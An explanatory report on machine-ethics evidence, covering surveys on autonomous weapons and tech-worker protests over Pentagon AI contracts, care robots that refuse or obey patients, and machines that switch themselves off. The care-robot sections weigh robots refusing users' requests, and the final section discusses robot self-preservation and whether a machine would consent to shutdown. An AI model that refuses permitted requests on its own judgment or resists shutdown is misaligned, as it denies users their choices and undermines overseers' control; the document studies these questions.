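Only 4 per cent of the people invited to take the survey replied, so the true proportions could be quite different. Respondents who had worked for a defence contractor were more positive than those who hadn't, but perhaps only because objectors avoid such employers. *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that ran the survey, compares it with a second one. CSET concludes that most professionals in the technology sector in both surveys were willing to work on defence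 projects, though their feelings depended on what the technology would do.

### A drone above a convoy

In *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum ran an experiment with 149 military personnel and 90 civilian staff from the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They repeated it with 294 civilians from an online crowdsourcing site.

In the vignette, a military convoy is taking supplies to a camp near Mosul, Iraq, with an armed drone overhead. The drone detects a car approaching at high speed. Four people are inside with large objects shaped like weapons, and the driver is a known member of an insurgent group. The drone attacks and kills all four, along with five children who were playing near the road.

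Some participants read that a human operated the drone, and others read that it was autonomous. A third version added that the autonomous drone weighed the pros and cons of several options before deciding to attack. Everyone then rated statements about the drone from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

The autonomous drones worried the ministry's staff more. Their average rating for "The actions of the drone worry me" was 53 for the human-operated drone, and 67 and 72 for the two autonomous ones. They also thought the human-operated drone showed more respect for human dignity, with an average of 36 against 28 and 24. The same number of people died in every version, so casualties cannot explain these differences. Since even the human-operated drone scored low on dignity, most of the offence to dignity may have come from the deaths themselves, whoever or whatever chose the target.

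The online civilians were also more worried by the autonomous drones, with averages of 66 and 70 against 58 for the human-operated one. But they saw little difference in respect for dignity, with averages of 31 for each autonomous drone and 29 for the human-operated one. Only the ministry's staff thought autonomous weapons had less respect for dignity, although Verdiesen and colleagues write in their summary that both groups did.

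The two groups also disagreed about blame. Civilians blamed the autonomous drones much more than the human-operated one (49 and 50 against 29), while the ministry's staff blamed the human-operated one slightly more. Both groups rated the statement "The drone is to blame for the action", and the ministry's staff may have read "the drone" as including its pilot.

Anxiety is weak evidence of a moral judgement. Verdiesen and colleagues concede that it is an emotion and not a moral value, and a soldier could be anxious about a drone simply because it was new. Both groups were less willing to support the military's use of autonomous drones than of human-operated ones, which is better evidence of disapproval.

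### What the public accepts

More recent research suggests that the public dislikes autonomous killing more than other military uses of AI, but does not firmly reject it. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

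The autonomous defence system received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain (3.89). The scale runs from 1 to 7, so its midpoint is 4, though Jungherr and colleagues give it as 3.5 in one place. They say people would probably have been less accepting of a weapon meant for attack.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked about autonomous weapons themselves, including whether they violate fundamental ethical norms. People who thought they did were less willing to accept the autonomous defence system, but were about as supportive as anyone else when the researchers combined all six uses into one score. The best predictor of that score was a belief that AI benefits society. Like the machine-learning researchers, many people evidently object to machines that decide to kill but not to armies that use AI.

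In a Gallup poll that Axios reported in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48 per cent of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39 per cent supported it, but opinions changed when people imagined another country building them. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults, reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 49 per cent wanted research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment, and 21 per cent favoured deployment.

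Another American poll, ARI's *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), found that 66 per cent wanted safeguards against the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The question combined the two, so someone who cared only about surveillance would also have said yes.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2015 poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted their own country to fight with remotely operated weapons instead of autonomous ones, and 60 per cent would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon. But in a 2024 survey in Japan, respondents showed no significant preference between the two, and cared more about avoiding civilian casualties than military ones.

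### Employees who refused

In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in images. They feared the military would use it for targeting. Google did not renew the contract, and said it would not support the use of AI in weapons. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019 and found that 59 per cent supported Google's withdrawal and 9 per cent opposed it.

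A larger dispute began in early 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "any lawful use" of their systems in classified operations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let them be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", as HRD reports in *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that its models were not yet reliable enough, which leaves open whether it would accept a reliable weapon.

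Employees of Anthropic's competitors supported it. More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 had signed by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories wanted their companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left the company over the controversy.

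About 600 Google employees asked the company to reject all classified military work. They argued that only this would guarantee that Google did not become associated with harmful uses, IBTimes UK reports in *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed the request openly. Google made an agreement anyway, and on 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies that would provide AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

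The wording of Google's contract with the Pentagon is weaker than the employees wanted. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC reporting, states that the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but should not use them for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". This permits autonomous weapons if human oversight and control are appropriate, so much depends on who decides what is appropriate. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts through a consistent process and in line with its AI principles.

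The people who left had different objections. René Mayrhofer, a Google director who resigned in June, is a pacifist who decided long ago not to work for armies engaged in offensive warfare, as Business Today reports in *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). He objects to taking part in such warfare, so his objection would apply equally to work on conventional weapons such as rifles.

Alex Turner objected to certain military uses of AI but would have accepted some military work. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the military deal from inside the company by organising a petition that more than 250 DeepMind employees signed, and by writing 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules as an alternative.

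Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October, had joined to work on routing electricity more efficiently. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she objected to the company's contracts with both the American and Israeli militaries and could not go on working for an employer that was going to help kill people. On this view, engineers can take part in killing without working on a weapon's software, because their work supports the company that supplies it.

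Turner applies a similar standard. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, had pledged in 2018 never to support the development or use of killer robots. Dean backed Anthropic in court, but Turner thought that staying at Google after it signed its own agreement was inconsistent with the pledge. Dean has since left, and Turner notes that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon. Whether Dean broke the pledge depends on what counts as support. Very few engineers support killer robots if only writing the targeting software counts, but a great many do if support includes working for any company that sells AI to an army without a strict ban on autonomous weapons.

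These resignations are far fewer than one might expect from the 31 per cent in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The comparison is not quite fair, because those respondents imagined that their organisation had decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, while Google agreed to provide general-purpose models that the Pentagon might use in one. Some employees may also have kept quiet out of fear. Liguori told the BBC that people at Google worried about retaliation and their careers; Google says its policies forbid retaliation.

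Nearly 900 signatures show that hundreds of people at two companies object to the contracts, but the letters can't establish what most employees think, because those who approve had little reason to write one.

### Arguments for and against

The most popular argument for military robots is that they save soldiers' lives. Among the roboticists in the 2007 survey, 81 per cent considered this a significant benefit. 53 per cent thought robots would save civilian lives and 69 per cent worried that robots would endanger civilians, so at least 22 per cent must have held both views. The two views are compatible, because a robot could aim more accurately than a frightened soldier and still mistake a farmer for a gunman.

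One reply is that governments may start more wars if fewer of their own soldiers will die, and 67 per cent of the roboticists thought robots would make wars easier to start. If robots cut the deaths in a typical war from 1,000 to 600, for example, total deaths would still rise if wars became more than about 1.67 times as frequent (1,000 ÷ 600), and nobody knows whether they would. The reply also applies to body armour and battlefield medicine, which few people would withhold from soldiers to discourage governments from fighting.

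Arkin hoped that robots might also obey the law of war, and a robot could in principle do so without fear or a desire for revenge. Critics reply that the law requires judgement. Verdiesen and colleagues describe two of its principles. An attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians, and must not cause civilian damage that is excessive for the attack's purpose. In the Mosul vignette, the drone identifies the driver correctly, but it is harder to judge whether stopping the car justified the deaths of five children. That depends on how dangerous the car was, whether the convoy could have escaped, and whether anyone could have known the children were there.

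Human soldiers get such questions wrong too, so machines should be compared with them rather than with a perfect judge. If tests showed that a machine made fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers in the same conditions, this objection would be much weaker. But the tests would have to resemble real war, including an enemy trying to deceive the machine.

Opponents also worry that nobody would be accountable for a machine's mistakes. In June 2026 a group of organisations and individuals warned in APC's *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* that the use of AI in military attacks creates new risks for accountability. But 79 per cent of the roboticists surveyed in 2007 named senior military authorities as responsible, 71 per cent the designer and 60 per cent politicians. A government could also make the commander who deploys a weapon answerable in advance for whatever it does.

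That would ensure that somebody was punished, but the person might not deserve it. A commander may have had no way to predict the mistake. The designer may not know that the weapon exists, if an army has built it around a general-purpose model and uses it in secret. Kirsch complained that Google knew little about how the Pentagon deployed its AI, and people who cannot find out what their software is doing cannot correct it. This is a good argument for giving designers more information and control, but it counts against autonomous weapons themselves only if no such arrangement could work.

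The argument from dignity is different because it would apply even to a better machine. On this view, it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person, even if a careful soldier would choose the same target, because the machine cannot understand what it is taking away. One reply is that an artillery shell understands nothing either, and that being shot by a soldier who hates them gives a victim little dignity. Defenders can answer that a person chose to fire the shell, but a person also chooses to launch an autonomous weapon. The disagreement is therefore partly about how closely a human decision must be connected to each death. Someone who wants a close connection should also object to some older weapons, such as landmines.

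## Should a machine provide a service that harms its user's health?

A care robot helps somebody who is old, ill or disabled. Unlike a weapon, it may harm its user by obeying them. If a patient asks for whisky or refuses a tablet, the robot can do what the patient wants or try to protect the patient's health.

People who have considered such cases generally prefer a robot that accepts a patient's refusal of medicine to one that overrides it, although many would let the robot ask again or tell a doctor. They are more divided about whether it should fetch things that are bad for the patient. Most of these people were care-home residents, library visitors or online volunteers, not engineers. The evidence about designers comes mainly from a robot that two researchers programmed and from one company's code of ethics.

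### A drink for Emma

In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, published a poll about two invented patients. Emma is 68, an alcoholic, and too frail to cook or fetch things. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her an alcoholic drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has left him unable to move his right side. His doctor has recommended a healthy diet to lower the risk of another stroke, but he tells his robot to bring him junk food.

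Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll that received 325 responses. Respondents chose whether the robot should obey never, sometimes, often or always, first if it belonged to the patient and then if it belonged to somebody else, such as a relative or a hospital. More than three-quarters thought the patient's own robot should obey at least sometimes, but fewer than half thought so if somebody else owned it. So over a quarter switched to "never", including almost half of those who had answered "always" for the patient's own robot.

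When the poll asked directly whether the owner's identity should matter, respondents split evenly. That is compatible with their other answers, because the people who switched answers may mostly have been those who thought it should.

One reason to care who owns the robot is that a hospital's robot acts for the hospital, which has a duty to look after its patients and would share the blame if it supplied them with vodka. This is a better reason than one respondent's argument that people should be able to do whatever they want with their property, because the drink will do Emma the same damage whoever bought the robot. But it has the awkward consequence that Emma may drink only if she can afford her own robot.

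The best argument for obeying Emma is that an alcoholic who can walk can get a drink from the kitchen. If the robot refuses, she loses a choice that other drinkers have because she is disabled. One reply is that nobody has a right to be served, and a friend may decline to pour her a drink. But she would have other ways to get one if a friend refused, which may not be true if the robot does. Another reply is that addiction weakens her control over what she asks for, so obeying her may not respect what she would choose on reflection.

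Refusing could also be dangerous. People heavily dependent on alcohol can have seizures if they stop suddenly, so a designer would need to know how much Emma drinks, a detail the poll did not include.

Some respondents proposed compromises. One wanted the robot to refuse once or twice and then obey. Another suggested that the patient and the doctor should go through the programming together. The second idea seems more promising, because Emma could set her own limit while sober and the robot would then enforce her decision.

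A third respondent thought a robot should "be wrong once in a while", as human nurses are. Robohub reports that the answer surprised the initiative's members, most of whom have a technical background and had assumed they should try to build robots that do the right thing as often as possible. The article does not give the respondents' occupations.

A robot can also harm people by being too helpful. ACCOMPANY, a European project on care robots, wrote a scenario about Marie, a 78-year-old with leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves around. A robot that fetched everything she asked for would slow her recovery, even if nothing it brought was unhealthy. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* describes how the project presented such conflicts to 123 older people and carers in 21 focus groups across France, the Netherlands and Britain.

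### When a patient refuses medicine

In medical ethics, competent adults have a strong right to refuse treatment but no equally strong right to receive whatever they ask for. Someone could therefore want a robot to accept a patient's refusal of a tablet without wanting it to bring Emma a drink.

Two researchers took the role of a robot's developers and surveyed 223 people in the United States to find rules that almost everybody would accept. Few of the respondents worked in research or health care. The invented patient, Annie, refuses her medicine and will develop an illness as a result. The survey included eight versions of the case, with illnesses ranging from slightly poor eyesight to acute schizophrenia. For each version, respondents chose which of 12 robot actions to permit. Six might invade Annie's privacy and six might restrict her freedom.

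Whatever the illness, respondents agreed that the robot could repeat its request but must never physically restrain her. For the three most severe illnesses, they also agreed that it could record her refusal and inform her doctor or someone she trusted. They thought it unacceptable for the robot to do nothing if she would develop acute schizophrenia. For the four mildest illnesses, they rejected most restrictions on her freedom.

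In about half of the 96 combinations of action and illness (12 × 8), more than 75 per cent of respondents gave the same answer. This is less agreement than it sounds, because respondents could only accept or reject each action, so 75 per cent is halfway between the smallest possible majority, 50 per cent, and unanimity. Respondents also disagreed about whether it was acceptable for the robot to tell the doctor about a mild illness, which is probably a much more common problem than acute schizophrenia. The researchers expected more agreement about a real robot in a particular home, since respondents may have imagined quite different machines, which is plausible but was not tested in the survey.

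A later experiment tested how a carer should talk to the patient. In early 2021, 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read about Lena, who was either a human nurse or a nursing robot. Lena's patient has no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it, and then either respects the refusal or tells the patient she will have to take it. Each participant read one of the eight versions and rated Lena from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

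| Rating of Lena | Respects the refusal | Does not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants thought it more acceptable to respect the refusal, but they rated Lena as slightly more competent and trustworthy when Lena insisted. Perhaps they expect a good carer to treat the medicine as important, even if they don't want the carer to make the final decision. A developer who measured only trust would therefore choose the robot that insists, while one who measured only moral approval would choose the robot that respects the refusal.

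Whether Lena mentioned benefits or harms, and whether she was a human or a robot, made no reliable difference to how acceptable participants found her behaviour. But they held the human more responsible, with an average rating of 4.44 against 3.30 for the robot.

### Robots that use force

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied a more extreme case, set in 2035. A doctor orders a nurse, who is either a human or a robot, to make sure that an unwilling patient takes some medicine. The nurse has reason to think that the patient could recover without it, and either medicates the patient by force or disobeys the doctor.

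In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland, rated the nurse on ten statements, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 7. When the nurse used force, the robot scored about one point lower than the human. When the nurse left the patient alone, the two scored about the same, so the participants did not simply dislike robot nurses.

Laakasuo and colleagues then tested other explanations. An experiment with 981 people recruited online tested whether participants had assumed that the robot was bad at its job. A robot that used force scored 0.58 points lower than a human even when both had a reputation for competence, and 0.68 points lower when both were incompetent. An experiment with 267 library visitors in Helsinki tested whether participants had feared that the robot would do more damage. The gap was 0.56 points if the patient was still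 alive and no worse the next day, and 0.70 if the patient had died of a sudden illness. A final experiment with 500 people online found a gap whether a human doctor or an AI had given the order.

Participants slightly preferred that an incompetent human nurse obey the doctor and use force, perhaps because they didn't trust her to judge when to disobey. They showed no such preference about incompetent robots.

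These results come from a case in which force was hard to defend because the medicine was not strictly necessary. People might be more tolerant of a robot that forced medicine on a patient who would die without it, or who was too confused to understand the choice.

The experiment with Lena found no such prejudice against robots, but Lena only told the patient to take the medicine. People may object particularly to a machine that uses physical force. But the two sets of studies also used different countries and stories, so a direct test would have to vary force within one experiment.

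Before the experiments, an anthropologist interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes (average age 80) about a story in which a robot nurse medicated a patient by force. Most disliked the story, mainly because the patient had lost control. Many focused so much on this that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

When the interviewer asked residents to imagine a human nurse instead, some thought that would be even worse, because a human would know what she was doing. Others preferred the human because she could ask the doctor to explain the order and then reassure the patient. Designers could partly address this concern by building a robot that connects the patient to the doctor before doing anything else. They would find it harder to satisfy residents who could not trust robots and thought they were cold.

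Two-thirds of the residents held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible for the forced medication. None of these studies asked programmers whether they agreed.

### How the Andersons' robot decides

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had to decide how a robot they were programming should respond when a patient refuses medicine. They used Nao, a humanoid robot that can bring a patient medicine, give reminders and email an overseer, usually a doctor. In *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American, they write that Nao was, to their knowledge, the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions.

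A robot that reminds a patient to take medicine has three duties: to make sure the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent harm, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each duty is binding unless another outweighs it. The robot violates the patient's autonomy if it gives reminders too often or contacts the doctor too soon, but the patient may suffer if it waits too long.

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson explain how to express this conflict in numbers. Each possible action gets a score for each duty, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it. The scores range from −1 to 1 for harm and autonomy, and from −2 to 2 for benefit.

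Suppose a patient will come to some harm without the medicine. Not notifying the doctor scores −1 for preventing harm and 1 for respecting autonomy. Notifying the doctor scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy. The robot subtracts the scores for not notifying from the scores for notifying, which gives 1 − (−1) = 2 for preventing harm and −1 − 1 = −2 for respecting autonomy.

These numbers alone do not show what the robot should do, because notifying the doctor is better by 2 on one duty and worse by 2 on the other. The Andersons therefore gave a learning program a set of cases with answers that they believed ethicists would agree on. The program produced a rule that fitted all the cases. Under this rule, the robot should notify the doctor if at least one of these conditions holds:

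- the difference for harm is at least 1;
- the difference for benefit is at least 3;
- the difference is at least −1 for harm, at least −3 for benefit and at least −1 for autonomy.

In the example, the difference for harm is 2, so the robot emails the doctor. The last condition applies when notifying the doctor reduces the patient's autonomy only slightly.

The scores change over time. The doctor tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm or loss of benefit missing it could cause, and how long each would take. In an invented example, a tablet would make a patient more comfortable, but missing it would do no harm. The doctor gives it the maximum benefit of 2 and says the patient will lose all of that benefit over four hours. For simplicity, the example assumes a steady loss.

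One hour after the patient refuses, the benefit score is −0.5 for not notifying the doctor and 0.5 for notifying, a difference of 1. After two hours the difference is 2, but the robot still accepts the refusal because the benefit at stake is too small and notifying would reduce the patient's autonomy too much (a difference of −2). After three hours the benefit scores are −1.5 and 1.5, the difference reaches 3, and the robot emails the doctor.

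The rule therefore contains a moral judgement about how much each duty matters. A difference of 1 is enough to justify contacting the doctor when the patient could be harmed, but 3 is needed when the patient would only miss a benefit. Someone who thought comfort as important as safety would want different thresholds.

An earlier version of the program learned a rule from four cases in which a health worker had to either accept a patient's refusal or try again. The rule then gave the answers that ethicists favoured in the other 14 cases. All 18 cases involved the same choice and the same three duties, so this result is weak evidence that the method would work for other dilemmas.

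An engineer might score bringing Emma the drink as −1 for harm and 1 for autonomy, and refusing as 1 and −1. Refusing then scores 2 higher for harm and 2 lower for autonomy, the same differences as for notifying the doctor in the first example, so a robot that applied the same rule would refuse. But a patient whose doctor receives an email can still decline the tablet, while Emma may have no other way to get a drink. The scale from −1 to 1 is too coarse to distinguish these two restrictions on autonomy.

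Engineers can score actions on a finer scale. A later version of the Andersons' robot had seven duties, and they scored notifying an overseer as a worse violation of autonomy (−2) than warning the patient (−1). Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) ran their method on a simulated robot and a real one. Somebody still has to choose the scores, and a doctor and an alcoholic might choose very different ones.

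The Andersons think that machines should not make decisions on their own where ethicists disagree. If ethicists are as divided about Emma as the poll's respondents were, her robot should presumably refer the request to a person. That would be sensible, but it would in effect refuse Emma the drink until someone answers.

### A company's code of ethics

Companies that sell robots to older people face the same conflict. Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ, a talking companion for people who live alone. ElliQ resembles a desk lamp and can't fetch drinks, but it can keep track of medicines and encourage healthier habits. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the code of ethics that the company wrote for its designers and engineers. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the company, including its chief executive, Dor Skuler.

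The code states that the user's benefit is "always paramount" and that the user's wishes "guide all interactions and decision making". These commitments conflict whenever a user wants something unhealthy. Berlinger and colleagues read the passage as prioritizing the user's agency, although "paramount" describes the user's benefit. A principle the company added in 2026 requires the AI to act in the user's best interest, but also states that the user's wishes should govern the AI's unprompted suggestions "when possible".

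The company that makes ElliQ lets a relative propose a goal, such as more exercise, but the robot promotes it only if the user agrees. Doctors and nurses can set some goals themselves, including instructions about medicines, but only if the user has chosen to connect them to the robot. These rules resemble the proposal that Emma and her doctor should program her robot together. They deal with some conflicts in advance but don't settle what the robot should do if the user later changes her mind.

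ElliQ also has limits that its user cannot remove. It will not manage the user's financial data even on request, and the company's internal guidance describes other things it must never say or do. To prevent users from relying on ElliQ too much, the company limits how often the robot starts a conversation each day and has it encourage contact with other people.

A code of ethics is weaker evidence than a survey of the people who work under it, because it records what a company was willing to promise in public. A company that sells companions has a commercial reason to appear trustworthy. Developers of gambling or alcohol-delivery apps, whose employers earn more when customers indulge, might judge these conflicts differently.

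Skuler has written that the team asked itself, "What kind of AI would we trust to live alongside our own parents?" This is a good question for a designer to ask about honesty or privacy, but it is a less reliable guide to Emma's case because people may be more protective of their parents than their parents would like. An engineer might want a parent's robot to withhold the whisky but expect their own robot to pour it.

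## May a machine destroy itself or switch itself off?

Some machines already destroy themselves or switch themselves off, and an international treaty requires certain landmines to do so. But no published survey or experiment seems to have asked engineers when a machine may do this. The available evidence consists of proposed or adopted rules for machines and surveys on related questions.

The word "suicide" causes confusion here. At about 4 p.m. on 20 June 2024, a robot that delivered documents for the city council in Gumi, South Korea, fell two metres down a staircase and stopped working. Asia Business Daily's *Silently Working Then Suddenly Rushing Down Stairs* reports that it had been spinning in place before suddenly rushing towards the stairs. One local headline read, "Why did the diligent civil officer do it?", according to Daily Sabah's *South Korea's first civic robot dies in 'suicide'*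 (2024).

Investigators had not yet found the cause, but the spinning looks more like a fault in the robot's sensors or software than a decision. Nobody reported any sign that the robot wanted to fall or understood what a fall would do to it. Some of the people who called it suicide were plainly joking. Xataka On's *A South Korean Local Government Hired an AI Robot for Administrative Tasks* quotes one who wrote, "I pray that scrap metal rests in peace". People readily used the word, but few of them can have believed that the robot chose to die. A more useful question is why a robot that worked near stairs could fall down them, since it might have landed on somebody.

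### Three reasons for a machine to end itself

A machine might destroy itself or switch itself off to protect people, because it is faulty or dangerous, or for reasons of its own. A delivery robot rolling towards a child could steer into a canal to avoid hitting the child. If it noticed that its brakes were wearing out, it could park and switch itself off. Or, with good brakes and nobody in danger, it could conclude that its existence was not worth continuing and drive into the canal.

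A machine's self-sacrifice or safety shutdown mainly raises questions about people, such as who is in danger and who relies on the machine. An article in The Conversation suggests there is arguably nothing wrong with destroying robots in war, because they have no lives to lose and no plans of their own. A sacrifice can still be a mistake, since a rescue robot that destroys itself to save one person cannot rescue anyone the next day.

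Not everyone treats robots as expendable. LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* describes an experiment in which adults considered whether to put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a robot with some human characteristics, or an obviously mechanical robot. As the title suggests, some participants spared the robot rather than save the people. But they were deciding whether to sacrifice a robot themselves, and might have felt differently about a robot that sacrificed itself.

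A machine's decision to end itself for its own reasons would be a moral question about the machine only if the machine at least had interests, meaning that things could go better or worse for it. It would also have to understand what ending itself meant and be able to act on reasons for or against it.

*Robots with Moral Status?* (2022) bases moral status on interests and distinguishes consciousness, which is having experiences of any kind, from sentience, which is having experiences that feel good or bad. If a machine saw colours but nothing ever felt good or bad to it, it would seem to have nothing to gain or lose by ending itself.

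A machine that had interests but could not understand its own destruction would be like a mouse. People could wrong it by destroying it, but it would make little sense to ask whether it may destroy itself. A machine with that understanding but no interests would be like a program that calculates when a factory should scrap it. For a machine with both interests and understanding, the question would resemble whether a competent adult may refuse life-saving treatment.

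It may be impossible to tell which of these descriptions fits. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, argues that this would leave people with two bad options. If they treat such machines as persons, they may give up real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice. If they don't, they may seriously wrong beings that matter as much as humans do.

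### Asimov's Third Law and a replacement

Under the third of Asimov's fictional laws, a robot must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two. The First Law forbids it to injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First.

The delivery robot must therefore steer into the canal to save the child. It must also do so if someone gives the order for fun, because obedience outranks self-preservation, but it may not do so for its own reasons.

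This ranking is implausibly strict about small risks. Suppose the robot costs £40,000, and driving into the canal would remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of killing a pedestrian. If its operator is willing to spend £2 million to prevent one death, removing this risk is worth £2,000 (£2 million ÷ 1,000), much less than the robot. By this calculation, the robot should destroy itself only when the risk is at least 2 per cent (£40,000 ÷ £2 million). Even people who object to putting a price on a death have to accept some risk, because a robot that destroyed itself over every tiny risk would do so soon after setting out.

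The ranking also fails in *Runaround* (1942), the story in which the laws first appeared. Two astronauts on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to collect selenium, but a gas near the selenium threatens to destroy it. Speedy retreats, returns when the danger recedes, and ends up circling. The order was casual, and Speedy's makers had strengthened its self-protection because it was expensive, so the laws requiring obedience and self-protection balanced each other. They worked more like the Andersons' weighted duties than a strict ranking. The astronauts break the deadlock by putting themselves in danger, which triggers the First Law.

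In 2009, two American researchers proposed three new laws that put the main duty on people. They objected that Asimov made the robot responsible for safety, although legally a robot is a product and its owner or manufacturer is liable. Under their First Law, nobody may deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it jointly meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

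Their Second Law requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. Such a robot could ignore a hacker who ordered it into the canal, whereas Asimov's robot would have to obey.

Their Third Law requires designers to give a robot enough independence to protect itself, as long as it can hand control smoothly to a person or another machine when necessary. They complained that many expensive robots could not protect themselves, although even a cheap robot vacuum cleaner can detect stairs. Bomb-disposal robots, for example, depended on remote operators who might be tired and saw events after a delay. The researchers compared this to an astronaut having to ask mission control for permission to duck. Engineers had known since the 1960s how to make a robot refuse a dangerous movement, but the extra sensors cost money.

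The requirement to hand over control also matters for safety shutdowns, because switching off can be dangerous. A robot that is lifting a patient out of bed should lower the patient before it stops, and a drone should land. The researchers wanted robots to return home if they lost radio signal and to stop moving if they lost satellite navigation. An engineer would have to decide which response is safer for each machine, and a law that only ranks human safety above the robot's existence is little help in making that decision.

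### Landmines that must destroy themselves

A landmine is a very simple autonomous machine, since it explodes without anyone's approval. It can kill a farmer years after a war has ended. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, therefore limits how long some mines may remain active.

The strictest limits cover anti-personnel mines that an army delivers from a distance, for example by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that permanently disables it, such as a battery that runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

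Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines. Up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, but at most 10 may still work after 120 days. If none of the 1,000 destroys itself late, the back-up must disable at least 990 of them, so it may fail in at most 1 per cent (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). A manufacturer with a better self-destruction mechanism could use a less reliable back-up. If only 5 per cent of mines failed to destroy themselves, the back-up could fail in 2 per cent of them (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001).

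The back-up has to work in mines whose first mechanism has already failed, but in a bad batch both mechanisms may fail in the same mines. Suppose the back-up fails in 0.5 per cent of mines, or 50 out of 10,000. If all 50 are among the 1,000 that did not destroy themselves, 50 mines will still work after 120 days, which is five times the limit. An engineer who tested the two mechanisms separately and multiplied their failure rates would miss this overlap.

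The rules are looser for other mines. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need not meet these limits if soldiers fence off the area, monitor it, and clear the mines before leaving. Remotely delivered mines of other kinds, such as anti-vehicle mines, need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and no numerical limit applies.

In effect, the treaty reverses Asimov's Third Law, because the mine must destroy itself or switch itself off unless it explodes first. Setting the limit at one in 1,000 was also a moral judgement, since it meant accepting that a few mines would go on threatening civilians. Governments made that judgement, so it is only indirect evidence of what weapons engineers think. An engineer could support the rule and still oppose autonomous weapons, which most AI researchers surveyed in 2019 opposed.

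### Would a machine agree to be switched off?

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018), a professor of business ethics and operations research at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a fully autonomous robot would consent to being powered down for repair. Hooker and Kim (2019) published a version under the same title that keeps the theory of autonomy but leaves out the passages on powering down and immortality.

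Hooker uses "autonomy" to mean more than working without human control. An autonomous machine's behaviour has a mechanical explanation, such as the software that produced it, but the machine's own reasons can also explain it. For example, a household robot might explain that it hasn't washed the dishes because its joints are rusting and a mechanic told it to avoid water. If it can routinely give such reasons, it counts as an agent, whether or not it has feelings.

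Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and Hooker thinks that reasons for unethical behaviour never are. A reason that justifies something for one agent must justify it for every agent in the same position. Someone who lies for convenience must therefore accept a policy of everyone lying for convenience. But if everyone did this, nobody would believe the lies, so they would not work. Hooker concludes that unethical behaviour is not really action, and that a truly autonomous machine must be ethical.

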